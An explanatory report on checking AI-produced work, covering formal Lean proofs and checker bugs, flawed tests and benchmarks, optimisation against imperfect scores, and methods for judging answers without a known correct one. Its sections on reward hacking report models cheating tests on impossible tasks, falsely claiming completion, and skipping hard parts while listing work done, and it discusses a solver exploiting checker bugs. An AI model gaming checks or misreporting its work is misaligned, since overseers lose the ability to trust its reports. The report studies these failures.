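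People writing formal proofs don't have to start from the axioms each time. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite. Even so, writing formal proofs used to be extremely slow. According to Hales, people spent about 20 work-years on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, for which mathematicians already had an ordinary proof.

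### What people had to read in the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, had no proof until November 20, 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released one he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that an independent checker called Nanoda accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes, so nobody had to read all of it to know that it was correct. People still had to read the statement being proved, because Lean can show that a statement has a valid proof but not that the statement is the one somebody intended (Lean Language Reference, *Validating a Lean Proof*).

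The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number (a number with a real and an imaginary part) and gives another. In Mathlib's formal version, if the function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The release also contained four related theorems. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts nineteen lines in the five statements together, or twenty-four with the axioms. Readers need to see the axioms because someone could fake a proof by adding its conclusion as an axiom. Alpöge's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

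Even a short formal statement can contain a mistake. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one there. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reports that the first formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis left out the exception for 1 until two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been zero, the formal statement would have been false even if the Riemann hypothesis were true. The value is about −0.977, so the omission made no difference.

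A statement that is false by accident does limited damage, because nobody can prove it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement but would reject any proof of it. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone wants to prove that all programs of a certain kind are safe, but defines the kind so that no program belongs to it. The kernel will accept a proof, but the theorem won't show that any real program is safe.

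Some theorems have statements that take far more reading to check than the Riemann hypothesis. AI has also produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The Xena post estimates that about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. A formal proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

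The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for certifying the proof. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers had accepted it.

On November 25, Anthropic released a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that its five statements are identical to the originals and that it passed six checkers in a run of about five hours. The essential reading therefore stayed at about twenty lines. The shorter proof is easier to study, but that is a separate job from verifying it. Mathematicians could be sure that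 the hypothesis was true before they could explain why. On November 22, Rubinstein's guide to the argument was already 265 pages long but still relied on thirteen intermediate claims that it did not prove outright.

### Mistakes in the proof checker

The checker is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a missing check. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains that an older version of another checker, Nanoda, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug that its developers had recently fixed. The Lean team had a fix for the kernel within an hour of the bug report.

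Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) argues from this case that a second checker can fail too, like a spare car towed on a trailer that also won't start. Its author knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs, and that the lesson is to keep both programs up to date. De Moura seems right that a second checker makes errors less likely, but AI weakens the usual reason for confidence, which is that two programs written by different people are unlikely to fail on the same proof by accident. A solver that can search for bugs in both may build a proof that exploits them.

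Lean's developers responded by proving theorems about the checkers. A new checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming set theory is consistent. That proof covers the checking method, but not the software that turns it into a running program. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, therefore recommends also using con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another programming language, because it is unlikely to share any remaining bug. Both checkers accepted the Riemann proof.

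Lean's manual recommends treating AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as possibly malicious. This is a precaution, not evidence that AI systems have been caught attacking the checker. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who created con-leche with Claude, reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

### Proofs about software

The same approach can show that a program never fails in a particular way. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. Such work used to take years of expert effort. Verifying the operating-system kernel seL4, for example, took 20 person-years.

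Programmers had already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test calls a library through an entry point. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and show that no input smaller than 64 megabytes causes a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Testing could never have tried every such input, because the number of them has more than 150 million digits. The proofs establish claims of the form "there is no flaw", which Wentworth had identified as the hard ones.

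The proofs cover only one type of flaw. A library that reads image files could display every picture in the wrong colours without crashing, and one that checks digital signatures could accept forged ones. The proofs also don't cover larger inputs or parts of a library that the tests never reach. They are about a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, so they apply to a real machine only as far as it behaves like the model.

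### Code that passes the tests

Most programs have no such proofs, and developers rely on tests, which compare a program's behaviour with the correct behaviour in chosen cases. SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading benchmark for AI programmers, gives a model a real problem reported in an open-source project and runs tests on the model's fix. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited were incomplete in the sense used earlier, because they rejected correct solutions.

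Tests can also be unsound. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that project maintainers would have rejected many of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench's tests. Maintainers have to work with a change for years, and may reject it because it is hard to read, duplicates existing code or breaks something that no test covers. The tests could be sound for checking that a change fixes the reported problem but unsound for checking that it is good enough to keep.

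FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, is meant to measure the second requirement by grading whether a maintainer would merge a change. The best result in Anthropic's November comparison was 49.1 percent, from Claude Fable 5.2. We can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from the stricter standard, because the tasks also differ from those in older benchmarks. The result does show that a model can solve most of an older benchmark and still have much room to improve when the grading is closer to what a maintainer wants.

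### Answer keys, tests and rubrics

Preparing an answer key or a set of tests makes a task easier to verify, as in Wei's earlier examples. For work with many parts, people can write a rubric, a list of requirements that a grader checks one by one. A rubric can also provide the ranking in Wei's fifth condition, because work that meets nine requirements scores higher than work that meets four.

Scoring an attempt only as a pass or a fail can hide gradual progress. In an experiment from August 2026, a researcher asked 12 AI models, released over about three years, to reproduce a published experiment in which two programs reveal pixels of a handwritten digit to persuade a third program which digit it is. Each model had three attempts, and the researcher checked each attempt against a list of 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed to reproduce the whole experiment, so by that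 measure the ability seemed to appear suddenly. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5.

A pass-or-fail check would have been almost useless for training the earlier models, because a model learns nothing from eight failures out of eight. The rubric could separate partial successes from complete failures, but only once some attempts partly succeeded. The earliest attempts were so poor that even the rubric had little to distinguish, and anyone looking at them might have concluded that the task couldn't be checked automatically. The researcher suggests that some tasks may look unverifiable today because attempts at them are still so poor.

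This was a single task with three attempts per model, and the researcher could write the 14 requirements because the original experiment had already been published in detail. Someone planning new research has no finished version to derive a list from. An attempt is also graded only on what is in the rubric. Some of the more advanced attempts looked mostly correct but were missing a minus sign, which made the two programs cooperate when they should have competed. These attempts would have passed a rubric that required only that both programs be present and take turns.

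### Picking the best of many attempts

Any imperfect check is open to optimisation. The simplest way to optimise is to generate N attempts and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose score and quality both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), and measure each in standard deviations above its average. If r is the correlation between them, Reddy and Karmakar prove that

average quality of the chosen attempt = r × average highest score among N attempts

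This follows if an attempt's quality is r times its score plus a remainder that is unrelated to the score. Picking the highest score makes the first part as large as possible but doesn't affect the remainder, which averages out to zero. The highest of 100 scores is about 2.5 standard deviations above average. The chosen attempt's quality is therefore also about 2.5 standard deviations above average with a perfect check (r = 1), but only about 1.25 with r = 0.5.

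More attempts can make up for a poor check, but it takes many more. Ten attempts with a perfect check give an average quality of 1.54, while matching that with r = 0.5 takes nearly 600. The formula predicts that quality keeps rising with more attempts as long as r is above zero, only more slowly.

That reassuring result depends on errors being normally distributed, which makes extreme errors very rare. A very high score then usually comes from a good attempt and some luck. When errors have heavier tails, meaning that very large ones are more common, a very high score may come almost entirely from the error. Suppose a check measures quality perfectly, except that one attempt in 1,000 triggers a bug and gets 10 points regardless of its quality. Other attempts are unlikely to score above 5, so an attempt that triggers the bug will probably get the top score, even though, on average, its quality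 is no better than the others'.

| Attempts | Quality with a perfect check | Quality with r = 0.5, normal errors | Quality with the rare bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.19 |
| 5,000 | 3.68 | 1.84 | 0.02 |

The bug hardly matters when choosing among 10 attempts, but it cancels almost all the benefit of choosing among 5,000. Someone who tested the check on ordinary attempts would still think it excellent, because score and quality have a correlation of about 0.95 in this example. If the attempts that trigger the bug are also worse than average, for instance because they contain no real solution, choosing from many attempts by score gives a worse result than picking one at random.

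### When the score rises and quality falls

Reddy and Karmakar observed a rise and fall of this kind in a small experiment on recovering a hidden program made of four simple arithmetic steps. They measured an attempt's real quality as the share of eight inputs for which it gave the right output. They checked attempts either by running them or by scoring them with a formula, fitted to 1,000 examples, that used only which steps appeared and in what order. Random attempts had an average quality of 0.08, and choosing the best of 2,048 by running them raised this to 0.83. With the formula, quality peaked at around 512 attempts and then fell to 0.10, although the formula's scores for the chosen attempts kept rising.

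In a larger version with about ten billion possible programs, quality levelled off instead of falling. The chosen attempts achieved about 32 percent of what a perfect check would have, although the correlation of 0.5 predicts half. AI judges on real programming problems did much better than predicted. Their correlation with actual correctness was only about 0.12, but they achieved 74 percent of the perfect result when choosing among 32 attempts, because they were good at recognising the best ones. The correlation is therefore a poor guide to how well a check ranks the top attempts, which determines the choice.

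Training can optimise a score much harder than picking from a list can. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues optimised language models against a fixed reward model and used a second, larger one as the gold standard. As optimisation continued, the first model's score kept rising while the gold-standard score peaked and then fell. Reddy and Karmakar saw an extreme case in their training experiment, where the score rose while the quality of the programs, measured by running them, dropped by 90 percent. Foldit's players had found similar faults in Rosetta's energy score without any training algorithm.

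### Cheating on impossible tasks

Developers can measure reward hacking by giving a model a programming task that nobody can complete honestly, so that any apparent success must be a cheat. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites two such results from the developers' own reports. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples.

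One figure counts attempts to cheat and the other counts false reports, so they don't show which model is more honest. They also don't show how often either model cheats in ordinary use, where an honest solution usually exists. Both companies have since released newer models. But Bowkis and colleagues note that such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder. That is a problem for supervision, because people most need to rely on the check when they can't easily do the task themselves.

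The Redwood Research post describes milder versions in daily work. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly skipped the trickier parts and then presented a long list of what it had done. When the user asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically replied immediately that it hadn't. The writer suspects that training had rewarded skipping the parts where a failure would be obvious. This is plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic can easily test it.

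### Defences and their limits

Developers can repair the check whenever somebody finds an exploit, as Foldit's scientists did, but exploits that nobody notices will survive. Developers can also optimise less, by generating fewer attempts or by penalising the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour, as Ouyang and colleagues did. In the example with the rare bug, stopping at 100 attempts would have avoided most of the damage. But it is hard to know where to stop without an independent measure of quality, and stopping early also gives up real improvements.

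A second check that the model never trains on can provide such a measure. If the training score rises and the second score doesn't, something has gone wrong. Developers can use the second score as a warning, but if they keep adjusting the training until that score looks good too, they are optimising against both checks.

Some defences aim at the model's behaviour instead. Character training is meant to give a model honest habits in general. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the check is acceptable there, in the hope that it won't learn to cheat elsewhere. According to the Redwood Research post, neither had solved the problem in practice. Having a separate copy of the model review the work helped in simple cases, but reviewers often missed cheating unless the user had told them what kind to look for, and sometimes they missed it even then.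 The writer gave about a 70 percent chance that this particular behaviour would become much rarer within a year, but thought something similar would very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check.

Reddy and Karmakar ran a tenth of the programs during training and repeatedly corrected the check, a reward model, by refitting it to the results. The resulting programs were six times as good as those from the run with the fixed reward model, and better than those produced when an AI judge supplied the corrections. If the reward model's refitted and fixed runs started from the same level, quality in the refitted run still fell by about 40 percent.

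If a check scores every attempt 20 percent too high, lowering all the scores by the right amount makes them accurate on average but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same bad attempt still wins. A useful correction has to lower the scores of attempts that exploit the check relative to the rest. To make that correction, developers need to know how those attempts really turned out, which was easy here because they only had to run the programs.

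## How can answers be judged when nobody holds the correct one?

People can have several judges vote, pay them in ways that reward honesty, look for contradictions in their answers, or wait for the outcome. These methods often work better than trusting one judge, but only waiting can reliably catch a mistake that all the judges share. This matters for step 3 of the argument for supervising AI, which is that people can correctly judge work that AI does better than they do. Developers now often use AI models as judges, and different models make many of the same mistakes.

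### Four kinds of missing answer

A correct answer can be missing for several reasons:

- The truth will appear later. Nobody knows yet who will win an election in 2028, but everyone will know afterwards.
- The truth is available at great cost. A laboratory can measure a protein's structure, but not the structure of every protein that someone designs.
- Experts disagree. Two doctors may read the same scan differently, with nobody in a position to say which of them is right.
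- The criterion is unclear. People who disagree about which of two poems is better may agree on every fact about both.

With forecasts and costly measurements, people can test a judging method on questions whose answers are already known, then use it on the rest. Experts who disagree can sometimes run an experiment for which they predict different results. Neither approach helps with the poems until someone decides what makes one poem better than another. Some cases are mixed, since reviewers of a research paper may disagree about whether a proof is correct, how much originality should count, or both.

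### Three judges who are each right 80 percent of the time

The simplest method is to go with the majority of the judges' answers. Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions and are each right 80 percent of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake on a question doesn't change the others' chances of being wrong about it. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. With nine such judges, this rises to 98 percent.

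If the three judges always err on the same questions, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time, the same as a single judge.

| | Independent errors | Errors always shared |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 89.6% | 80% |
| Judges are unanimous | 52% | 100% |
| Unanimous verdict is right | 98.5% | 80% |

A unanimous verdict is strong evidence if the judges err independently, but it is worth no more than one judge's opinion if they all make the same errors. The judges' answers alone may not show which is true, because three judges with independent errors, each right 99.9 percent of the time, would also agree on almost every question.

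Real judges usually fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges both accept a false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the judges' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both error rates are 20 percent, both judges accept a false claim 4 percent of the time when ρ is 0, 12 percent when it is 0.5, and 20 percent when it is 1.

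### Different AI models, same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. If they had picked among the three wrong options at random, they would have matched 33 percent of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

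Random guessing is a weak baseline for measuring shared errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The answer key may also contain mistakes, in which case two models that both answer correctly would count as sharing an error. Mistakes in the key could explain some of the more extreme cases, such as a question reported in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) on which all 37 models tested chose the same wrong answer out of nine.

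These shared errors reduce the value of adding more judges to a vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority opinion of 100 people. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent, while a panel with independent errors would have reached about 94 percent.

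Kohli translates the correlation into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

People disagreed about many of the sentence pairs. If 55 people choose one answer and 45 another, models that side with the 45 may have a defensible reading, so some of these shared "errors" may not be errors. But Kohli also had the models compare pairs of AI responses, and on that task the panel was worth only 2.0 votes.

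Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but both models in a mixed pair accepted a false claim almost as often (8.9 percent against 9.8 percent). With a second type of classifier, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. A second judge's accuracy therefore probably matters more than who made it.

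### Estimating accuracy without the answers

A majority vote counts a careless judge as much as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate the judges' error rates and the unknown answers together. It needs a record of how several judges answered many of the same questions, and works as follows:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as provisionally correct.
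2. Estimate each judge's error rates by comparing their answers with the provisional ones.
3. Recalculate how likely each answer is, giving more weight to judges with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

This can work because accurate judges agree with others more often. Imagine that Ana is right 90 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, while Ben and Carl are each right 60 percent of the time, all with independent errors. Ana agrees with Ben when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58 percent of the time. She agrees with Carl equally often, but Ben and Carl agree with each other only 52 percent of the time. If each judge is equally accurate on both kinds of question, then for any two judges

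2 × agreement − 1 = (2 × first accuracy − 1) × (2 × second accuracy − 1)

The three agreement rates give three such equations, enough to find the three accuracies if the judges do better than chance. If Ana then says yes while Ben and Carl say no, and both answers were equally likely to begin with, the odds for yes are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6), or 4 to 1, even though a majority vote would pick no.

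The method assumes that the judges' errors are independent, and it can go badly wrong when they aren't. If Carl copies Ben, they agree every time, and the same equations give both of them an accuracy of 100 percent and Ana, the best judge of the three, only 58 percent. Hiding a few questions with known answers among the others, as crowdsourcing projects do, would expose this mistake.

Even when the calculation could use the correct answers, neither this method nor weighting models by accuracy closed more than 11 percent of the gap between the actual accuracy of Kohli's panels and the accuracy they would have had if the models' errors were independent.

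### Paying for honest reports

Judges may also lie or not bother to look. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, pays each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's. For example, a new kettle is equally likely to be good or bad, and each buyer's experience matches its true quality 80 percent of the time. The organiser collects the buyers' reports and pays for them as follows:

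1. Take one buyer's report and work out how likely another buyer is to report "good". The probability is 68 percent if the first buyer reported "good" and 32 percent if they reported "bad".
2. Look at what another buyer, chosen at random, actually reported.
3. Pay the first buyer more if step 1 gave that report a high probability, for instance 1 + ln(probability) dollars.

If the other buyers are honest, a buyer earns an average of 37 cents by reporting honestly and 10 cents by reporting the opposite of their experience. The organiser never needs to find out whether the kettle is good, but must know the probabilities in advance, and the buyers must believe the same ones.

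The scheme fails if the buyers collude. If they all agree to say "good" whatever happens, each earns 61 cents, more than they would earn by answering honestly, and the organiser learns nothing.

Paying people to check work is also difficult when the work is nearly always fine. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, study this problem in blockchains, which are shared records that many separate parties verify. If cheating is very rare, a verifier earns most by reporting "success" without looking. Zhao and colleagues propose adding marked test items, so that there is always something to find, and comparing the verifiers' reports. They also point out that an earlier payment rule gives top pay to a verifier who reverses every report, because the rule measures only information and reversed reports contain just as much of it as honest ones.

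### Surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes the need for the organiser to know the probabilities. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how everyone else will answer. The payment has two parts. One rewards accurate predictions, and the other, the information score, rewards answers that are more common than people expected:

information score = ln(share who gave the answer / typical predicted share)

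For example, 100 people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Sixty say yes, but the typical prediction is that 75 will. Those who say yes score ln(60/75) = −0.22, and those who say no score ln(40/25) = 0.47. "No" is right, because the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this also tend to predict many wrong answers, because they know the mistake is common.

People do best by answering honestly because they usually think an opinion is more common if they hold it themselves. Each person should therefore expect their own opinion to be more common than the group predicted. This assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's.

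Prelec's method gives people a reason to report what they believe, but it doesn't improve their evidence, so an honest answer can still be false. For example, if 10 percent of people believe a baseless rumour and the typical prediction is 3 percent, because most people have never heard of it, the rumour is more common than predicted and its believers score well.

### Training models on each other's answers

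AI developers can use the same payments as training rewards. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score one model's answer by how much it helps a small "expert" model predict another model's answer to the same question:

score = ln(probability of the second answer, given the first) − ln(probability of the second answer alone)

The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, without using the correct answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well. In a separate test, direct judges were worse than random guessing at detecting deception by models 5 to 20 times their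 size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

These results suggest that a weak supervisor can get useful information out of stronger models by comparing them. But the guarantee of honesty applies only to a model acting alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion to further research. Even if no model is trying to deceive, one model's answers can also help predict another's because they make the same mistakes.

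Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the Bayesian truth serum to train a model not to give in to users who insisted on a wrong answer. The model answered each true-or-false question many times, each time predicting how its other answers would split between true and false. The truth-serum score served as the reward. After training, the model changed 4 percent of its answers under pressure from a user, down from 23 percent, and its accuracy under that pressure rose from 80 to 93 percent.

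Prelec's theory may not explain the improvement, because honesty is also a stable strategy under two related reward rules that did not reduce the problem. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that rewarding rarer answers more helps. The model also gave the right answer 80 percent of the time before this training, so the experiment shows that the method can help a model stick to answers it already gets right, but not that it works on questions the model would otherwise get wrong.

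### Letting a model label its own examples

A model may know more than it reports, or more than its supervisors do. Methods for drawing out this knowledge without human labels are called unsupervised elicitation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a set of unlabelled claims and a model that has not yet had any training on human feedback. Their procedure is:

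1. Label a few claims, typically eight, as true or false at random.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the existing ones.
3. Resolve any contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum that both have the label "true".
4. Keep the change if the labels as a whole have become easier to predict from one another and less contradictory. Early in the search, sometimes keep a change that makes things worse, so as not to get stuck.
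5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, revising earlier labels where needed.

Fine-tuning on these labels gave 77.0 percent accuracy at judging solutions to school mathematics problems, compared with 78.1 percent for correct labels. When asked which of two blog posts a man had written, the model was right about 80 percent of the time, while people were right 60 percent of the time. The researchers also trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet with a reward model built this way. On average, it scored as well as a version trained with human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower ones for mathematics and code. However, the scores came from another Claude reward model, which may have missed some of the same errors.

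The procedure works only if the intended criterion stands out to the model. To show this, the researchers invented a person who prefers poems that mention the sun. They asked the model only which poem was better. Nothing in that question indicated the person's preference, so the model's labels were no better than guesses.

A more worrying failure occurs when the model finds a consistent pattern other than the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, asked a model to sort politicians' statements by whether they were factually correct. Most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. The researchers also tried training sets in which nearly all the examples were of one kind, as when most code inspected for sabotage is harmless. No method did reliably well on these tests. On a real task beyond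 human ability, supervisors might not notice that the labels reflected something other than the truth.

### Looking for contradictions

Contradictions can show that someone is wrong even when nobody knows the answer. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 percent chance of winning the same election, at least one figure is too high. Another test uses the rule that the chance of two events both happening equals the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. A forecaster who gives a bill a 50 percent chance of passing, and a court a 40 percent chance of striking it down if it passes, should give a 20 percent chance that both happen.

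In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues applied ten such tests to AI forecasts and later compared the results with what happened. They measured error by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Violations of the two-event rule correlated with this error at 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. Checking that the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 100 percent was much less informative, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36.

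These correlations come from a few models that are now old, and they arise partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. They also don't show that consistency produces accuracy. A forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything passes several of the tests. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts more often passed the tests that the adjustment targeted, but they did not become reliably more accurate. The researchers have also prepared 3,000 checks on forecasts about events up to 2028, which can expose bad forecasters now but can't confirm good ones until the outcomes are known.

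Gorbett and colleagues use contradictions to measure the errors that two models share. They give both models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 out of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those pairs they also accept the true one. An observer who knows no arithmetic can see the 6 contradictions and be sure of at least 6 shared errors. In the other 4 pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which looks to the observer like a correct answer. Training models to be more consistent could therefore make their shared errors harder to find without making them rarer.

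### Waiting for the outcome, or paying for it

To judge a forecaster by results, people have to record the forecasts, agree in advance what will count as each outcome, wait, and then compare the forecasts with what happened. One outcome proves little, because an event with a 70 percent chance fails to happen three times in ten. If one forecaster always says 70 percent for such events and another always says 50, it takes more than 80 events before the first one's expected lead in Brier score is twice its typical random variation. Judging by results also doesn't work when the outcome comes too late to be useful or never comes, as when a government rejects a plan and nobody finds out how it would have turned out.

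When the correct answer can be obtained but is expensive, an unreliable judge can still help people decide where to spend their money. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. AI models answered them, and another model screened the answers before experts looked at any. It checked whether each answer fitted the question, was factually and logically sound, and was correct overall. It repeated each check and rejected any answer that failed even once.

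The researchers first tested such screens on 500 answers to other hard questions whose solutions were known. About 65 of the answers were right. When simply asked to judge correctness, one model accepted 59 of these but also nearly 390 wrong ones. The strictest screen, which required approval from two models, accepted 40 answers, of which 16 were right. Rejecting everything would have given more correct verdicts than any screen did, so the share of correct verdicts is a poor measure here. The strictest screen was useful because it raised the share of right answers from 13 percent in the full set to 40 percent among those accepted, although it rejected three-quarters of the right ones.

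Answers to 144 of the unsolved questions passed the screen. When the paper appeared, people had checked 91 of these and confirmed 10 as correct. Many of the wrong answers cited references that didn't exist, which the screen missed. The ten correct answers are worth having because they solved questions that had stumped a community for years, and experts found them without reading every answer. But anyone who trusted the screen alone would have accepted a wrong answer about nine times in ten. The screens were also unreliable for ranking the models, since four of the five models came first under at least one screen.

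### Errors that no vote can remove

Averaging judges' scores removes the mistakes that differ from judge to judge but leaves the ones they share. If twelve judges each add two points to any essay that sounds confident, their average is also two points too high. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates the effect of averaging twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Random variation in their average falls to 29 percent of a single judge's, but the panel removes bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. The panel's scores therefore look much more dependable than a single judge's but are almost as biased.

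*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, people can't identify an error shared by a whole panel of judges from the judges' scores and disagreements. They need evidence from outside the panel, such as a measurement, an outcome or a careful expert check. A small amount can be enough to reveal a large problem. If a tenth of a panel's unanimous verdicts are wrong, checking 30 of them at random, using a method that doesn't share the panel's bias, has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one error.

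Judges may also disagree about what makes an answer good, in which case there is no correct answer for them to miss. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer short summaries and 40 percent prefer complete ones. A vote on individual summaries will favour the short ones, and Dawid and Skene's method will treat everyone who prefers completeness as inaccurate. Paying people to be honest will only confirm that both groups mean what they say, and checking their answers for consistency may find no fault with either group.

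A good method would at least identify such questions. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political statements about how society should be run. They wanted correct solutions to score high, incorrect ones to score low, and the political statements to score in between. None of the methods did this reliably. A vote can still be a fair way for people to choose a criterion, as in an election, but winning the vote doesn't make the majority more likely to be right.

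## Can AI critics, debaters or provers make a hard answer verifiable?

AI critics, debaters and provers can sometimes make a hard answer verifiable. They help when they notice something the judge would miss but can confirm once it is pointed out. AI critics have helped people find more flaws, and debates between AIs have made human judges somewhat more accurate. But a helper that is no better than the judge adds little, and the methods with mathematical guarantees depend on assumptions that many real tasks don't meet. This matters because part of the argument for supervising AI relies on AI assistants helping people judge work that is too complex for them to judge alone.

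Critics, debaters and provers all try to supply the certificate that a hard answer lacks. A critic points out a flaw (for example, an input that makes a program fail), a debater attacks the other side's case, and a prover gives evidence for its answer that the verifier can check. These helpers are usually AIs much like the one that gave the answer, so they may overlook the same flaws.

### Do AI models verify better than they solve?

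AI researchers often use "generation-verification gap" in a narrower sense than this report has so far. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it as the improvement a model gets by filtering its own answers:

gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps − accuracy of all its answers

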